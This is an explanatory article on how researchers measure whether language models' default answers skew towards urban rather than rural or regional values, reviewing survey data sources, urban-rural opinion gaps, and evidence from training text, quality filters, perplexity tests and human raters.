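# Do language models reflect urban values more than rural and regional ones? How the skew is measured

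## What would it mean for a language model to have urban or regional values?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them about marriage, immigration, religion and how to bring up children, and the chatbots' answers will be closer to some people's views than to others'. Researchers can measure a model's values by comparing its answers with people's, without assuming that the model believes anything. In this sense, a model has urban values if its answers resemble those of people in cities more than those of people in the countryside, and regional values if they resemble those of people in one part of a country (a state, a province, a census division) more than those of people in another.

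### How place could get into a model

In pretraining, developers collect a large amount of text, most of it from the web, and train the model to predict it. People who write a lot online therefore shape the model more than others do, and if city people write more than their share, their views may carry extra weight. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) suggests a similar mechanism for heavy internet users, who agreed with models more than average in its European data. But the people who spent the least time online also agreed with models more than average, so the amount a group writes online probably doesn't affect a model's values that directly.

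Developers also discard much of the text they collect. They do much of this with quality filters, programs that select which web pages are good enough to train a model on. A filter that rated the prose of newspapers and universities above that of a village notice board would skew the text before training started.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training: raters write good example answers or pick the best of several answers from the model, and further training moves the model towards what the raters prefer. Urban or regional values could enter at this step through the raters, whose preferences may reflect where they live and went to school, and through the instructions their employer gives them. Wightman and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies post-training as one source of bias in language models.

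### Three things that go by the same name

Researchers and journalists use "urban bias" for at least three different things.

One way a language model could have urban or regional values is for its default answers, the ones it gives when told nothing about who is answering, to match those of urban or regional people. Wightman and colleagues measured whose values models match by putting 47 questions on values and opinions from a European survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each model every question 20 times, without describing a respondent, and compared its most frequent reply to each question with the replies of 50,116 people.

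Another is how well a model can answer as somebody else. Researchers test this with persona prompting, in which they tell the model to answer as a person with stated traits. In *WORLDVALUESBENCH*, Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) gave models a country, an urban or rural home and a level of education, and asked how a survey participant with those traits would rate, for instance, the importance of leisure time. A model can score well by predicting rural people's answers even if its own default answers are unlike theirs.

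An urban skew could also appear in what a model knows and says about places. The model might get facts about a small county wrong, describe farm towns as backward, or tell every young graduate to move to the capital.

Strictly speaking, a model's values are skewed only if its default answers match one group's answers more closely than another's. A sociologist who has always lived in a big city might predict farmers' answers very well but share hardly any of them. And a model with almost no information about Nebraska could still give a typical Nebraskan's answer on divorce. A model's failure to imitate a rural person is therefore evidence about how well it predicts rural answers, not about its values, though people sometimes offer it as proof that those values are urban. That failure matters a lot to a company that wants to use models in place of survey respondents. It matters less to someone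 who asks about their marriage without saying where they live, because that person gets the default answer.

The value skew is a model's distance from rural answers minus its distance from urban answers, so a positive skew means the model is closer to urban answers. A skew of zero means the model is equally far from both groups, and it may represent both poorly. A positive skew doesn't show that the city itself is the cause, because if graduates cluster in cities, a model that matches graduates will look urban too.

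### The surveys on the human side

To measure how far a model's answers are from those of rural people, nearly all researchers rely on a handful of large surveys for rural people's views. Each survey records where respondents live in its own way, which limits what researchers can conclude about a model from it.

The World Values Survey has the widest reach. The German archive GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories for the seventh wave, interviewed from 2017 to 2022. Zhao and colleagues used a slightly smaller release. The organisers closed that wave in April 2024 with a last update that added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study, a sister project. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page gives its planned span as 2024 to 2026.

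The World Values Survey has little information about place for a project of its size. The seventh-wave variable that Zhao and colleagues used has only two values, urban and rural, so a suburb has to be coded as one or the other. Older waves have more gaps. The pooled file in IHSN's *World Values Survey Official Aggregate 1981-2008* (2013) has a code for size of town, but no valid entry for 98,254 of its 257,597 people. The fifth wave added a third category, "mix", to urban and rural, but the Jordanian file in IHSN's *World Values Survey 2007, Wave 5* (2021) has no valid entry for any of its 1,200 respondents. Wightman and colleagues raise a different concern, which is that after decades of publications, models' training text probably includes both the survey's questions and its results.

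They used the European Social Survey instead. Its eleventh round, from 2023 and 2024, covers people aged 15 and over in private households in 29 European countries and Israel. Respondents classify their own surroundings by answering a question that, according to ARK's *European Social Survey* page, read in the first round in 2002, "Which phrase on this card best describes the area where you live?" The card lists a big city, the suburbs or outskirts of a big city, a town or small city, a country village, and a farm or home in the countryside. These options give more detail than an urban/rural split, but the choice depends a good deal on the respondent's judgment. FORS (2019), a Swiss data archive, reports that 52.5% of respondents in Switzerland in 2016 chose the village and 7.6% the big city.

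There are two main sources for the United States. One is the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The survey's *What's New in 2024* reports that the 2024 round surveyed 3,986 people, 677 of them from an extra sample of Hispanic, Black and Asian American and Pacific Islander respondents. The codebook entry *xnorcsiz* lists the ten codes of the survey's best place variable, which range from central cities of more than 250,000 people, through suburbs and small towns, to open country.

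That variable is still public for 2024, but the General Social Survey's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section* lists two other measures of place size as restricted. The survey's staff now release less data because computing has made it easier to identify anonymous respondents. Up to 2022, the public data placed each respondent in one of nine census divisions, such as New England or the Mountain states. From 2024, it gives only four regions: Northeast, Midwest, South and West. The nine divisions are still available for the older years as *region_7222*. Researchers studying models therefore can't use the public file to get current opinions for American regions smaller than these four.

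The other American source is the American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults whom the Pew Research Center recruits by post from a random sample of home addresses and surveys repeatedly. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes Wave 198, from late August 2026, with 5,166 respondents. Of the panel members invited to that wave, 92% answered, but the rate falls to 3% once Pew counts everyone who ignored the first letter or later dropped out. Pew corrects for this with survey weights, which count some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. The weighting takes into account census region crossed with metropolitan status, among other things, so people outside metropolitan areas in the South, for example, count in proportion to their share of the population. Any differences in opinion between the few who answer and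 their neighbours who ignored the letter are harder to correct.

Pew Research Center's *Codebook and instructions for working with American Trends Panel data* (2018) lists two simple place variables: metropolitan or non-metropolitan status, which Pew assigns by county, and census region, which it assigns by postal code.

### One village, several answers

Suppose a village of 1,200 people is surrounded by fields, in a county that has a market town of 12,000 and where 30% of workers drive to jobs in a nearby city. Is the village rural?

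The US Census Bureau would count the village as rural. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications*, the bureau defines an urban area as a densely built-up area with at least 2,000 homes or 5,000 people, and everywhere else is rural. The federal budget office classifies whole counties. It adds an outlying county to a metropolitan area if at least 25% of the county's workers commute to the centre, so the village is metropolitan under its rules and in Pew's data files. The General Social Survey's *srcbelt* entry describes a now restricted code that uses "rural" only for counties with no town of 10,000 or more, so the village isn't rural under that code because the market town is in its county. A villager given the European card would presumably choose "country village" without hesitation.

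Such villages are common. By the Economic Research Service's figures for 2020, 56% of the 66.3 million Americans whom the Census Bureau counts as rural live in metropolitan counties. Conversely, 36% of people in non-metropolitan counties live in towns dense enough to count as urban. A study of language models that relies on the metropolitan code puts most of rural America, in the census sense, on the urban side of its comparison. If people in commuter villages think like people deeper in the country, this shrinks the measured gap between the two groups and could hide a real skew. If they think like suburbanites, the metropolitan code is the better one. The Economic Research Service sensibly recommends choosing the definition to suit the purpose, but studies that reuse somebody else's survey have to use the code it came with.

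One solution is to ask people whether their community is urban, suburban or rural. Pew Research Center (2018) did this for the opinion chapters of a report on American communities, but used county classifications for the chapter on population change. In Pew Research Center's *Evaluating what makes a U.S. community urban, suburban or rural*, people's answers matched official classifications fairly well for rural areas and badly for urban ones. In counties that a federal health agency's scheme classifies as rural, 68% of people called their community rural, but in its urban counties only 45% called theirs urban. Under a second federal scheme, the figures were 68% and 32%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how to classify suburbs. Measuring a value skew requires an urban group as well as a rural one, so two studies could agree closely on who is rural and still get different skews.

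Self-description has a subtler problem, and for this subject I'd expect it to matter more.

How people describe the place they live is related to their politics. Pew Research Center's *Urban, suburban or rural?*, an analysis of 13,200 American adults, compared Democrats and Republicans who live in similar places, as measured by population density, distance from a major city or the amount of light visible from space at night. Democrats were more likely to call the place urban, and Republicans were more likely to call it rural. The differences were modest, and density was still the main predictor of which description people chose. A "rural" group built from self-descriptions will therefore include slightly more Republicans than one based on location alone. A model whose answers lean towards the Democrats would then look slightly more urban than it would if county codes defined the groups. The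 European card could have the same weakness, though Pew's analysis covers only Americans.

### Why the South is not a stand-in for the countryside

Studies of American opinion often report results by census region, the part of the country where somebody lives. Region is different from settlement type, the kind of place somebody lives in, so a poor match with the South is not necessarily a poor match with rural people. The census South includes Houston, Atlanta, Miami and Washington, DC, as well as the hollows of West Virginia and the Mississippi Delta. The Northeast includes northern Maine as well as New York City. The South is also very large, and its three divisions supplied 1,415 of the 3,544 respondents to the General Social Survey in 2022, or about 40%.

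If a model's default answers were further from Southerners' answers than from Northeasterners', religion, party or race could explain the gap, and it might be just as large for people in Atlanta as for people on a Georgia farm. To find out, a researcher has to compare city residents across regions and, separately, rural residents across regions. Pew crosses region with metropolitan status in the same way for its weights. Splitting respondents this way quickly produces small groups. New England had only 177 respondents in the 2022 General Social Survey before any split by settlement type, and Pew gives a margin of error of plus or minus 7.5 percentage points for a group of 252 people in its August 2026 wave.

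## How far do urban and rural people differ in their values?

The gap between urban and rural people's answers to a question limits the measurable skew, because a model can't be closer to one group than to the other if both give the same answers. The gap is wide on some questions and absent on others, and it varies a lot between countries.

### Rich countries and poor ones

Until recently, few researchers had looked beyond a handful of Western democracies to check whether cities are more liberal than the countryside. In *Progressive cities*, Luca, Terrero and Lee (2021) used survey data from 66 countries to compare urban and rural people's attitudes to immigration, gender rights and family life. City people were significantly more progressive, even after the researchers allowed for measurable differences in who lives in cities, but only at higher levels of economic development.

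The study is based on evolutionary modernisation theory, developed mostly by the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart. It holds that people who grow up unsure of food, income or safety tend to value tradition, conformity and loyalty to their own group, while people who grow up taking survival for granted care more about choosing how to live and are more willing to let others choose too. Inglehart called the second set self-expression values. The theory explains why people in rich countries tend to be more liberal than people in poor ones but, as Luca and colleagues point out, it barely covers cities.

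The idea that material security makes people more liberal could extend to cities in two ways. City people in poor countries are usually much more secure than villagers, so the gap in values might be widest there. Or urban life might make a difference only once enough people reach a certain level of security, which too few do in poor countries, even in cities. The results fit the second version, and Luca and colleagues conclude that people must have certain material needs met before cities can become more liberal than the countryside.

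I consider that conclusion tentative because the data are cross-sectional. They compare rich and poor countries with each other and don't follow any country as it gets richer. Small gaps could also have a simpler explanation. If nearly everyone in a country disapproves of divorce, its city people can't differ much from its villagers on the subject, whatever effect cities have on values.

Luca (2024), in *Drifting further apart?*, found that urban-rural gaps in values within Europe had narrowed significantly in recent years, though trends differed by country. Luca also found that the European divide was milder than the American one and varied by issue. Researchers who compare a model with American survey answers are therefore using a wider urban-rural gap than those who use European ones.

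### What Americans disagree about

Pew Research Center's *What Unites and Divides Urban, Suburban and Rural Communities* (2018) has the most useful American figures. It draws on a survey of 6,251 adults in February and March 2018. The table shows some of their answers, in percent, by the type of community they said they lived in.

| Share of adults who say that... | Urban | Suburban | Rural | Urban minus rural |
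|---|---|---|---|---|
| newcomers from other countries strengthen American society | 64 | 56 | 40 | 24 |
| white people have at least a fair amount of advantages that Black people lack | 69 | 60 | 47 | 22 |
| government should do more to solve problems | 70 | 51 | 49 | 21 |
| legal same-sex marriage is good for society | 63 | 59 | 46 | 17 |
| abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 61 | 59 | 46 | 15 |
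| significant obstacles still make it harder for women to get ahead | 60 | 55 | 53 | 7 |
| they are very satisfied with their social life | 28 | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| they feel optimistic about their life all or most of the time | 42 | 45 | 42 | 0 |

The margin of error is 4.2 points for the urban group and 3.2 for the rural one, so a difference of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance. The first five gaps are much larger. On each of these questions, more than half of urban people and fewer than half of rural people agree with the statement. Comparing only the majority answers would make the groups look completely opposed, even on abortion, where they are 15 points apart.

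The bottom two rows are about how people's lives are going, which isn't quite the same as their values. Among Pew's social questions, urban and rural people come closest to agreeing on the one about women, where majorities everywhere say that obstacles remain.

Suburban people are closer to city people on same-sex marriage and abortion, and closer to rural people on the role of government. This affects any survey that sorts people only into urban and rural. If a researcher counted suburbs as urban and weighted the two groups by their number of respondents, the gap on government would shrink from 21 points to about 8, while the gap on same-sex marriage would fall only from 17 to about 14. *Voting and Attitudes Along the Red Rural–Blue Urban Continuum*, from the Carsey School of Public Policy, describes American attitudes as a gradient from the largest urban cores to the most remote counties.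 The notable exception is that people in the suburbs of smaller metropolitan areas vote and think more like rural people.

Urban and rural Americans disagree even more about guns than about immigration. In a June 2023 survey, Pew Research Center (2023) found that 65% of rural adults thought gun ownership increases safety, compared with 34% of urban adults. Rural people were also more than twice as likely as urban people to own a gun in polls by both Pew and YouGov. Axios' *Almost two-thirds of Americans either own a gun or would buy one* (2023) gives Pew's figures as 47% in rural areas, 30% in suburbs and 20% in urban areas, while YouGov found 35% in rural areas and 14% in cities. The question about safety is a better measure of values than ownership is, because someone on a farm may need a gun for practical reasons unrelated to politics.

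Religion probably belongs on the list too. The American Communities Project, which sorts American counties into types of community, still found deep divisions over race, culture and religion in its 2025 survey. But its types are finer than urban and rural, so its results don't directly measure the gap between city and countryside.

### How much of the gap is about who lives where

Rural and urban Americans differ in age, education and race, which affect people's opinions wherever they live. The same Pew Research Center report analysed census data from 2012 to 2016 by county and found that 18% of people in rural counties were 65 or older, against 13% in urban counties. Among adults aged 25 and over, 19% in rural counties had a bachelor's degree, against 35% in urban ones. Rural counties were 79% white and urban counties 44%. Older people and people without degrees tend to have more traditional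 views, so some gap between city and countryside would exist even if living in a place never changed anybody's mind. Social scientists call this a compositional effect, and use the term contextual effect for cases where living in a place does change people's minds.

Age explains little of the American urban-rural gap on same-sex marriage. Urban adults are 17 points more likely than rural adults to say its legalisation is good for society. The gap is also 17 points among Millennials, 15 among Generation X, 8 among Baby Boomers and 15 among the oldest generation. If the gap existed because rural areas have more old people, it would mostly disappear when people of similar ages were compared.

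Race accounts for more of the urban-rural gap on the question about white advantages. Rural people are 22 percentage points more likely than urban people to say that white people benefit little or not at all. The difference is 18 points among white people and 12 among everyone else, so part of the overall gap comes from the larger share of white people in rural areas.

Rural areas' smaller share of graduates can't by itself explain most of the American urban-rural divide on immigration. The urban and rural shares of graduates differ by 16 points. Even if graduates were 40 points more likely than other people to say that newcomers strengthen the country, which would be a very large difference, education would account for only about 6 points (0.16 × 40) of the 24-point gap in the table. Age, race and income could account for more of the gap.

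Party seems to explain more than where people live. Pew Research Center found that the gaps on abortion and on whether the economic system is fair virtually disappear when urban Republicans are compared with rural Republicans, and urban Democrats with rural Democrats. On same-sex marriage, a gap remains among Republicans, with 71% in rural areas and 56% in urban areas calling legalisation a bad thing. On immigration, a gap remains mainly among Democrats, with 75% in urban areas and 65% in rural areas saying newcomers strengthen society.

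But controlling for party differs from controlling for age, because many people choose a party because of their views on abortion. Holding party constant therefore removes some of the difference in values that the comparison was supposed to measure. The abortion result shows that the divide follows party lines, not that rural and urban people agree.

The best estimate of the urban-rural gap that remains after demographic controls comes from Europe. In *Cosmopolitan Immigration Attitudes in Large European Cities*, Maxwell (2019) used European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2016 on native-born people in 13 West European countries. Maxwell combined six questions about immigration into a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). On average, people in each country's largest city scored 0.10 higher than people in villages and the countryside. The gap was widest in Switzerland, at 0.18, and narrowest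 in Germany, at 0.05.

A relative figure can make the urban-rural divide sound larger than a tenth of the scale. Research Live's *A different country*, for example, reports that rural Europeans were 55% more likely than city people to deny that immigration enriches the national culture. That would be true if 20% of city people and 31% of rural people denied it.

When Maxwell compared people with similar education and occupations, the differences between the largest cities and everywhere else fell by roughly half. After Maxwell also controlled for age, sex, citizenship and having immigrant parents, they ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the kind of place. The differences between social groups were much bigger: professionals with post-secondary education scored 0.21 to 0.26 higher than manual workers without secondary education in every kind of place, from the largest city to the countryside.

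### Do cities change people, or attract them?

Luca et al. and Maxwell both find that some of the urban-rural difference in values remains after demographic controls, but they interpret it differently. Luca et al. take it as a sign that cities help to spread progressive values. Maxwell thinks it mostly reflects people with liberal views choosing to live in cities.

A survey that interviews everyone once can't show whether cities make people more liberal or liberal people move to cities. Maxwell used the Swiss Household Panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, to track views on equal opportunities for foreigners before and after people moved to a major city. Over a period of six years, movers' views did not drift away from other people's after the move, as they should have if city life made people more liberal. People who later moved to a city already had more positive views of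 foreigners before they left, even compared with people who had similar education and jobs. Among people who had spent their whole lives in one Swiss municipality, there was no significant difference between city and countryside. In Germany, Maxwell looked at moves into big-city neighbourhoods with the fewest ethnic Germans and again found no change.

There is less support for the other half of the sorting explanation, that people who dislike immigration leave the cities. In Switzerland, people who wanted better opportunities for Swiss citizens than for foreigners were less likely to leave. Maxwell suggests that this is because leavers tend to be younger and better educated.

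I find the Swiss evidence fairly convincing on adults' views of immigration, but it doesn't test views on gender roles or family life, which were part of the 66-country study. The number of movers is also modest (332 people in one of the Swiss analyses), so the research could have missed a small effect of city life. Maxwell also cites other research in which neighbourhoods did affect attitudes. Dutch people became more positive about immigrants as the immigrant share of their neighbourhood grew, while Germans who moved to more ethnically mixed neighbourhoods became more negative.

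Where people live could also affect their values indirectly. A teenager in a remote area may be less likely to go to university because the nearest one is three hours away. If university makes people more liberal, part of the apparent effect of education is due to where people grew up, and controlling for education hides it. Maxwell acknowledges this possibility but couldn't test it.

In *The urban-rural divide and residential contentment as antecedents of political ideology*, Gimpel and Reeves found that rural Americans are much more attached to their neighbourhoods than people in big cities are, and that this attachment accounts for part of the ideological gap. People who like their town as it is may be wary of change. But contented conservatives may also be more likely to stay where they are, so sorting could again be part of the explanation.

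### Most of the variation is within each group

In the 2018 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, 58% of those in rural areas said that most people in cities have values different from their own, and 53% of those in urban areas said the same about rural people. But values differ far more among people within each group than between the averages of the two groups.

Ratings of Donald Trump from the same survey are a good example because the gap is one of Pew's widest and the answers fall into five levels instead of two, though a rating of a politician is not really a value. Respondents rated Trump from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), and the table shows the percentage of each group at each level.

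| Rating of Trump | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Very warm (76–100) | 13 | 30 |
| Somewhat warm (51–75) | 6 | 10 |
| Neutral (50) | 10 | 11 |
| Somewhat cold (25–49) | 8 | 8 |
| Very cold (0–24) | 62 | 40 |
| No answer | 1 | 1 |

"Very cold" is the most common answer among both city and rural people. For the two columns to match, 22 of every 100 city people would have to change their answer. In a random pairing of a city person and a rural person who both answered, the rural person gives the warmer rating 47% of the time, the city person does 21% of the time, and they choose the same category 32% of the time.

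The same point can be made with variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the categories are numbered from 1 (very cold) to 5 (very warm) and people who didn't answer are left out, the urban average is 2.0 and the rural average is 2.8. The standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from their own group's average, is about 1.5 for urban people and 1.7 for rural people, roughly twice the gap between the averages. If the two groups are the same size, that gap accounts for about 6% of the total variance, and disagreement within the groups accounts for the rest. By the same calculation, the urban-rural difference accounts for about 6% of the variance on whether newcomers strengthen American society and about 2% on whether abortion should be legal.

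## Does the training text favour cities and educated writers?

The views of city people and graduates could be overrepresented because of who writes web pages, which pages crawlers (programs that copy web pages) collect, which of those pages quality filters keep, and who rates a model's answers. The evidence is strongest for the filters, and it is firmer that they favour educated writers than that they favour cities.

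### Who writes online

The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 82% of the world's urban residents have access to the internet, compared with 63% of rural residents. The gap is mostly in poorer countries. According to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025), urban residents were 2.6 times as likely as rural residents to be online in Africa, but only 1.1 times as likely in high-income countries. So in the United States or Britain, lack of access can explain only a small part of any skew.

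Which sites people use probably matters more. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. It trained GPT-3, the 2020 successor, partly on an expanded version of that collection, so Reddit users helped choose the text for both models. In a Pew Research Center survey from January to June 2026, 27% of urban adults, 29% of suburban adults and 16% of rural adults used Reddit. The gap by education is wider. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that about 40% of graduates used the site in 2025, compared with 15% of people with a high school diploma or less. Rural Americans use Facebook more than urban Americans do (57% visit it daily, compared with 49%), but outside crawlers can't access most of what they write there.

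These surveys count the people who use a site, not those who write its posts or the pages it links to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined an open copy of GPT-2's training text and found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian were the largest sources, with 1.5% each, and nearly all of the top ten were national or international news outlets. Their journalists presumably live mostly in or near big cities, so a rural reader's link to the Guardian still adds text from a London newspaper.

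For the rest of the web, the best evidence comes from *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which collected the pages where website owners introduce themselves from 10.3 million English-language sites. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the 2.6 million that belonged to individuals, the most common line of work was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, which appeared on 1.1 million. Such jobs are probably more common in cities, but the study recorded only each site's country, not whether its owner lived in a city.

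### Wikipedia's thin countryside

Developers train models on Wikipedia and also use it as a sample of good writing when they build filters, so any urban bias in it can affect a model in both ways. *Not at Home on the Range* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2016) compared 218,709 English articles about places in 3,109 American counties. Rural counties had more articles per head, with one for every 467 residents in the most rural counties and one for every 2,238 in the most urban.

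The rural articles were worse, though. When the urban share of a county's population was 31 percentage points higher, the share of its articles that Wikipedia's volunteers graded as at least useful to a casual reader was 48% higher in relative terms. Controlling for income, age, race, politics and occupation reduced that figure only to 41%.

Part of the reason is who wrote the articles. Johnson and colleagues found that editors who did at least a tenth of their work on places in a single county wrote 37.6% of the text about the most urban counties and 4% of the text about the most rural ones. Bots and batch-editing tools produced 4.5% of the text in a typical big-city county and 23.4% in a typical rural one. Sentences that a bot generates from census tables contain no opinions on subjects such as marriage, so a model can't learn much about rural values from them.

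Education may matter more than city life in some countries. In China, articles about more urban areas linked to a wider variety of other articles, but this advantage vanished once Johnson and colleagues controlled for other local traits. Among those traits, the share of graduates was the most strongly associated with the variety of links.

Biographical data has a similar gap. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined the database that stores facts for Wikipedia and its sister projects. Of the 1.8 million people whose birthplaces Kronk could classify, 2.5% were born in rural places, against a world baseline of 27.4%. The true shortfall may well be smaller, because Kronk could not classify a birthplace for 72% of the people in the database, and village entries may be more likely than city entries to lack the map coordinates that the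 method used. The method also applied one recent map to all periods, so somebody born in a village that later became part of a city counts as urban.

### How GPT-3's filter treated school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues carried out the founding study of place and quality filters. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter, which OpenAI had described but not released, to find out whose writing it would keep.

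The filter is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability that something belongs to one of two classes. Gururangan and colleagues gave it 240 million words and other text fragments from sources that OpenAI had treated as good (equal parts Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) and the same amount of raw text from Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web. The program learned a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To score a new document, it adds up the weights of what the document contains to get a total, *z*, and converts that total to a number between 0 and 1:

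score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score near 1 means the document resembles the good sources, and a score near 0 means it resembles the raw web. The rebuilt filter sorted 91.7% of unseen test documents correctly. The filter had no data about authors or places, so any preference for city writing must come through the words.

Unlike most web pages, American high school newspapers show where their writers live, because each school has an address. They're also roughly the same kind of writing. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019, and scored each one. They averaged the scores by school and ran a regression on the 968 schools with good enough data, to estimate how much the average score changes with one trait while the others stay the same.

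The table shows the main results and two versions in which the researchers added further traits. An asterisk marks a statistically significant coefficient, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time.

| Trait | Main version | With students' race | With Republican vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population (0 to 1) | −0.069* | −0.073* | −0.021 |
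| Graduates' share of adults in the ZIP code (0 to 1) | 0.059* | 0.049* | 0.067* |
| Each doubling of the median home value | 0.010* | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Each doubling of the number of students | 0.006* | 0.005* | 0.006* |
| Republican share of the county's 2016 vote (0 to 1) | not included | not included | −0.114* |
| R-squared | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

In the main version of the regression, a school in an entirely rural county has an average score 0.069 lower than an otherwise identical school in an entirely urban one. For a public school with 1,000 students, 16 students per teacher, homes worth about $260,000 and graduates making up 35% of local adults, the regression predicts an average score of about 0.32 if the county is all urban and about 0.25 if it is all rural. A developer who kept articles in proportion to their scores would keep about 32 of every 100 articles from the urban school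 and 25 from the rural one.

Most comparisons are less extreme. Two counties whose rural shares differ by 30 percentage points would differ by about 0.02. The education coefficient compares a ZIP code with no graduates to one with only graduates, and no real ZIP codes differ that much. Pew reported graduate shares of 19% in rural American counties and 35% in urban ones, and that gap accounts for a difference of less than 0.01.

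The effects add up, however. Suppose one school is in an all-urban county where 60% of adults are graduates, and another is in an all-rural county where 15% are. If the urban school also has four times as many students and nearby homes cost four times as much, the predicted gap between the two schools is about 0.13.

Together, the traits account for 14% of the variation in schools' average scores (an R-squared of 0.14). The rest comes from things the regression leaves out, so plenty of rural papers must score higher than urban ones.

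### City, party or subject?

The last column of the table weakens the case for an urban bias. Once the regression includes the county's Republican vote, the rural coefficient shrinks by more than two-thirds and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Gururangan and colleagues left the vote out of their main version because rural counties tend to vote Republican, which makes the two traits hard to separate, and because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to affect how students write. That's a reasonable choice, but we still can't tell from the data whether the filter gives lower scores to rural papers as such or to papers from conservative places. The coefficient for graduates, by contrast, stays significant in all three versions.

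An article's topic also strongly affects the score the filter gives it. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 0.25 higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 0.09, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 0.05. All of these effects except that of the pronouns are larger than the difference in score between an all-urban and an all-rural county.

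A friendly interview with a graduating student, who advised younger students to drink coffee and hand in their work, scored 0.001, while an article on Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. The school-level regression didn't control for subject or length, so rural papers might have scored lower because they ran more short pieces about school life.

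These results do not mean that the filter removes rural opinions. Election articles score highly because of words such as "Trump" and "president", which both his supporters and his opponents use. To find out whether the filter treats the two sides differently, a researcher would have to score articles that argue opposite positions on the same subject in similar prose. The filter also scored articles from unreliable news sites about as highly as those from reliable ones, so a high score does not mean that an article is good in the ordinary sense.

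### Other filters, other preferences

Developers use many filters besides GPT-3's. Lucy and colleagues tested ten on their collection of websites. Six filter for quality, either by resemblance to a sample of good text or by fixed rules on features such as length and repetition. The other four are meant to identify English. Each site came with its owner's self-description, so the researchers could see whose pages a filter would drop.

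With the tested version of GPT-3's filter, discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages would remove 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% of those from estate agents' sites. Keeping only the top tenth would retain 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that learn from a sample of text. This fits the education gradient among school newspapers, though occupational prestige isn't the same as education.

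Other results don't fit the idea that filters simply select for metropolitan taste. One filter compares pages with Wikipedia by measuring how predictable their wording is. Keeping only its top-scoring tenth would keep 19% of the pages from sites about God and church, nearly twice the average rate. One English-identification filter gave especially high scores to the pages of people who called themselves Christian, Catholic or missionaries. Pages by individuals also survived more often than pages by organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite.

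For quality filters, a site's subject generally mattered more than the part of the world it came from. The English-identification filters gave low scores to pages from Asia even when the researchers compared sites on the same subject, partly because many of those pages mix English with another language. *AboutMe* can't confirm or refute the rural result from the school newspapers, because it counted pages from both Montana and Manhattan simply as American.

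The filters in both studies come from models and datasets released up to 2023. Some developers have since adopted classifiers that score how educational a page is. It isn't clear whether these would increase or reduce the skew towards cities. They might drop a village notice board and a chatty school interview, but they might also keep an agricultural college's guide to soil and drop a big-city gossip column. The coefficients for GPT-3's filter can't be assumed to apply to these classifiers without a new test.

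### Which places do pretrained models fit best?

Another approach is to test the trained model instead of its training text, which developers often keep secret. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) did this in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, using English tweets from 927 places around the world. The models they tested came from two families, Facebook's OPT and BigScience's BLOOM, and were small by today's standards.

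They measured perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, and the text has *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln *p*)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing at random among 20 equally likely words. A lower perplexity means that the model predicted the text better. Dunn and colleagues built every sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, so that differences in subject would not distort the comparison.

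The models predicted American tweets best. On the larger OPT model, American samples were on average 1.17 standard deviations below the worldwide mean, British ones were 0.84 below, and Indian ones were 1.06 above. Places within India also differed from each other much more than places within Britain did.

Dunn and colleagues found no real relationship between how well models predict tweets from a place and how connected that place is, using international air traffic as a rough measure of connectedness. If the models had learned mainly from big, well-connected cities, they should have predicted tweets from those cities best. Several of the places with the lowest perplexity, meaning the best predictions, were in the middle and south-west of the United States rather than in the coastal metropolises.

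This is some evidence against a big-city skew, but it can't settle whether there is an urban one. Each of the 927 places is the area within 25 kilometres of an airport, so the study compares larger cities with smaller ones and has no properly rural sample. Perplexity also depends on more than the views in a text, since a model might predict a tweet badly because it contains unfamiliar slang or a local street name. And a model can predict a sentence well without expressing the same view in its default answers.

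### Who rates the answers

School newspapers, websites and tweets provide evidence only about pretraining. Raters later judge the model's answers, and their choices could strengthen or cancel a skew in the text.

A rater's country wouldn't show whether they live in an urban or rural area. A Filipino rater might live in Manila or a fishing village, and an American rater might live in Brooklyn or rural Kansas. A developer would need to record each rater's education and whether they live in an urban or rural area, give everyone the same pairs of answers, and check whether rural and urban raters with similar schooling choose differently.

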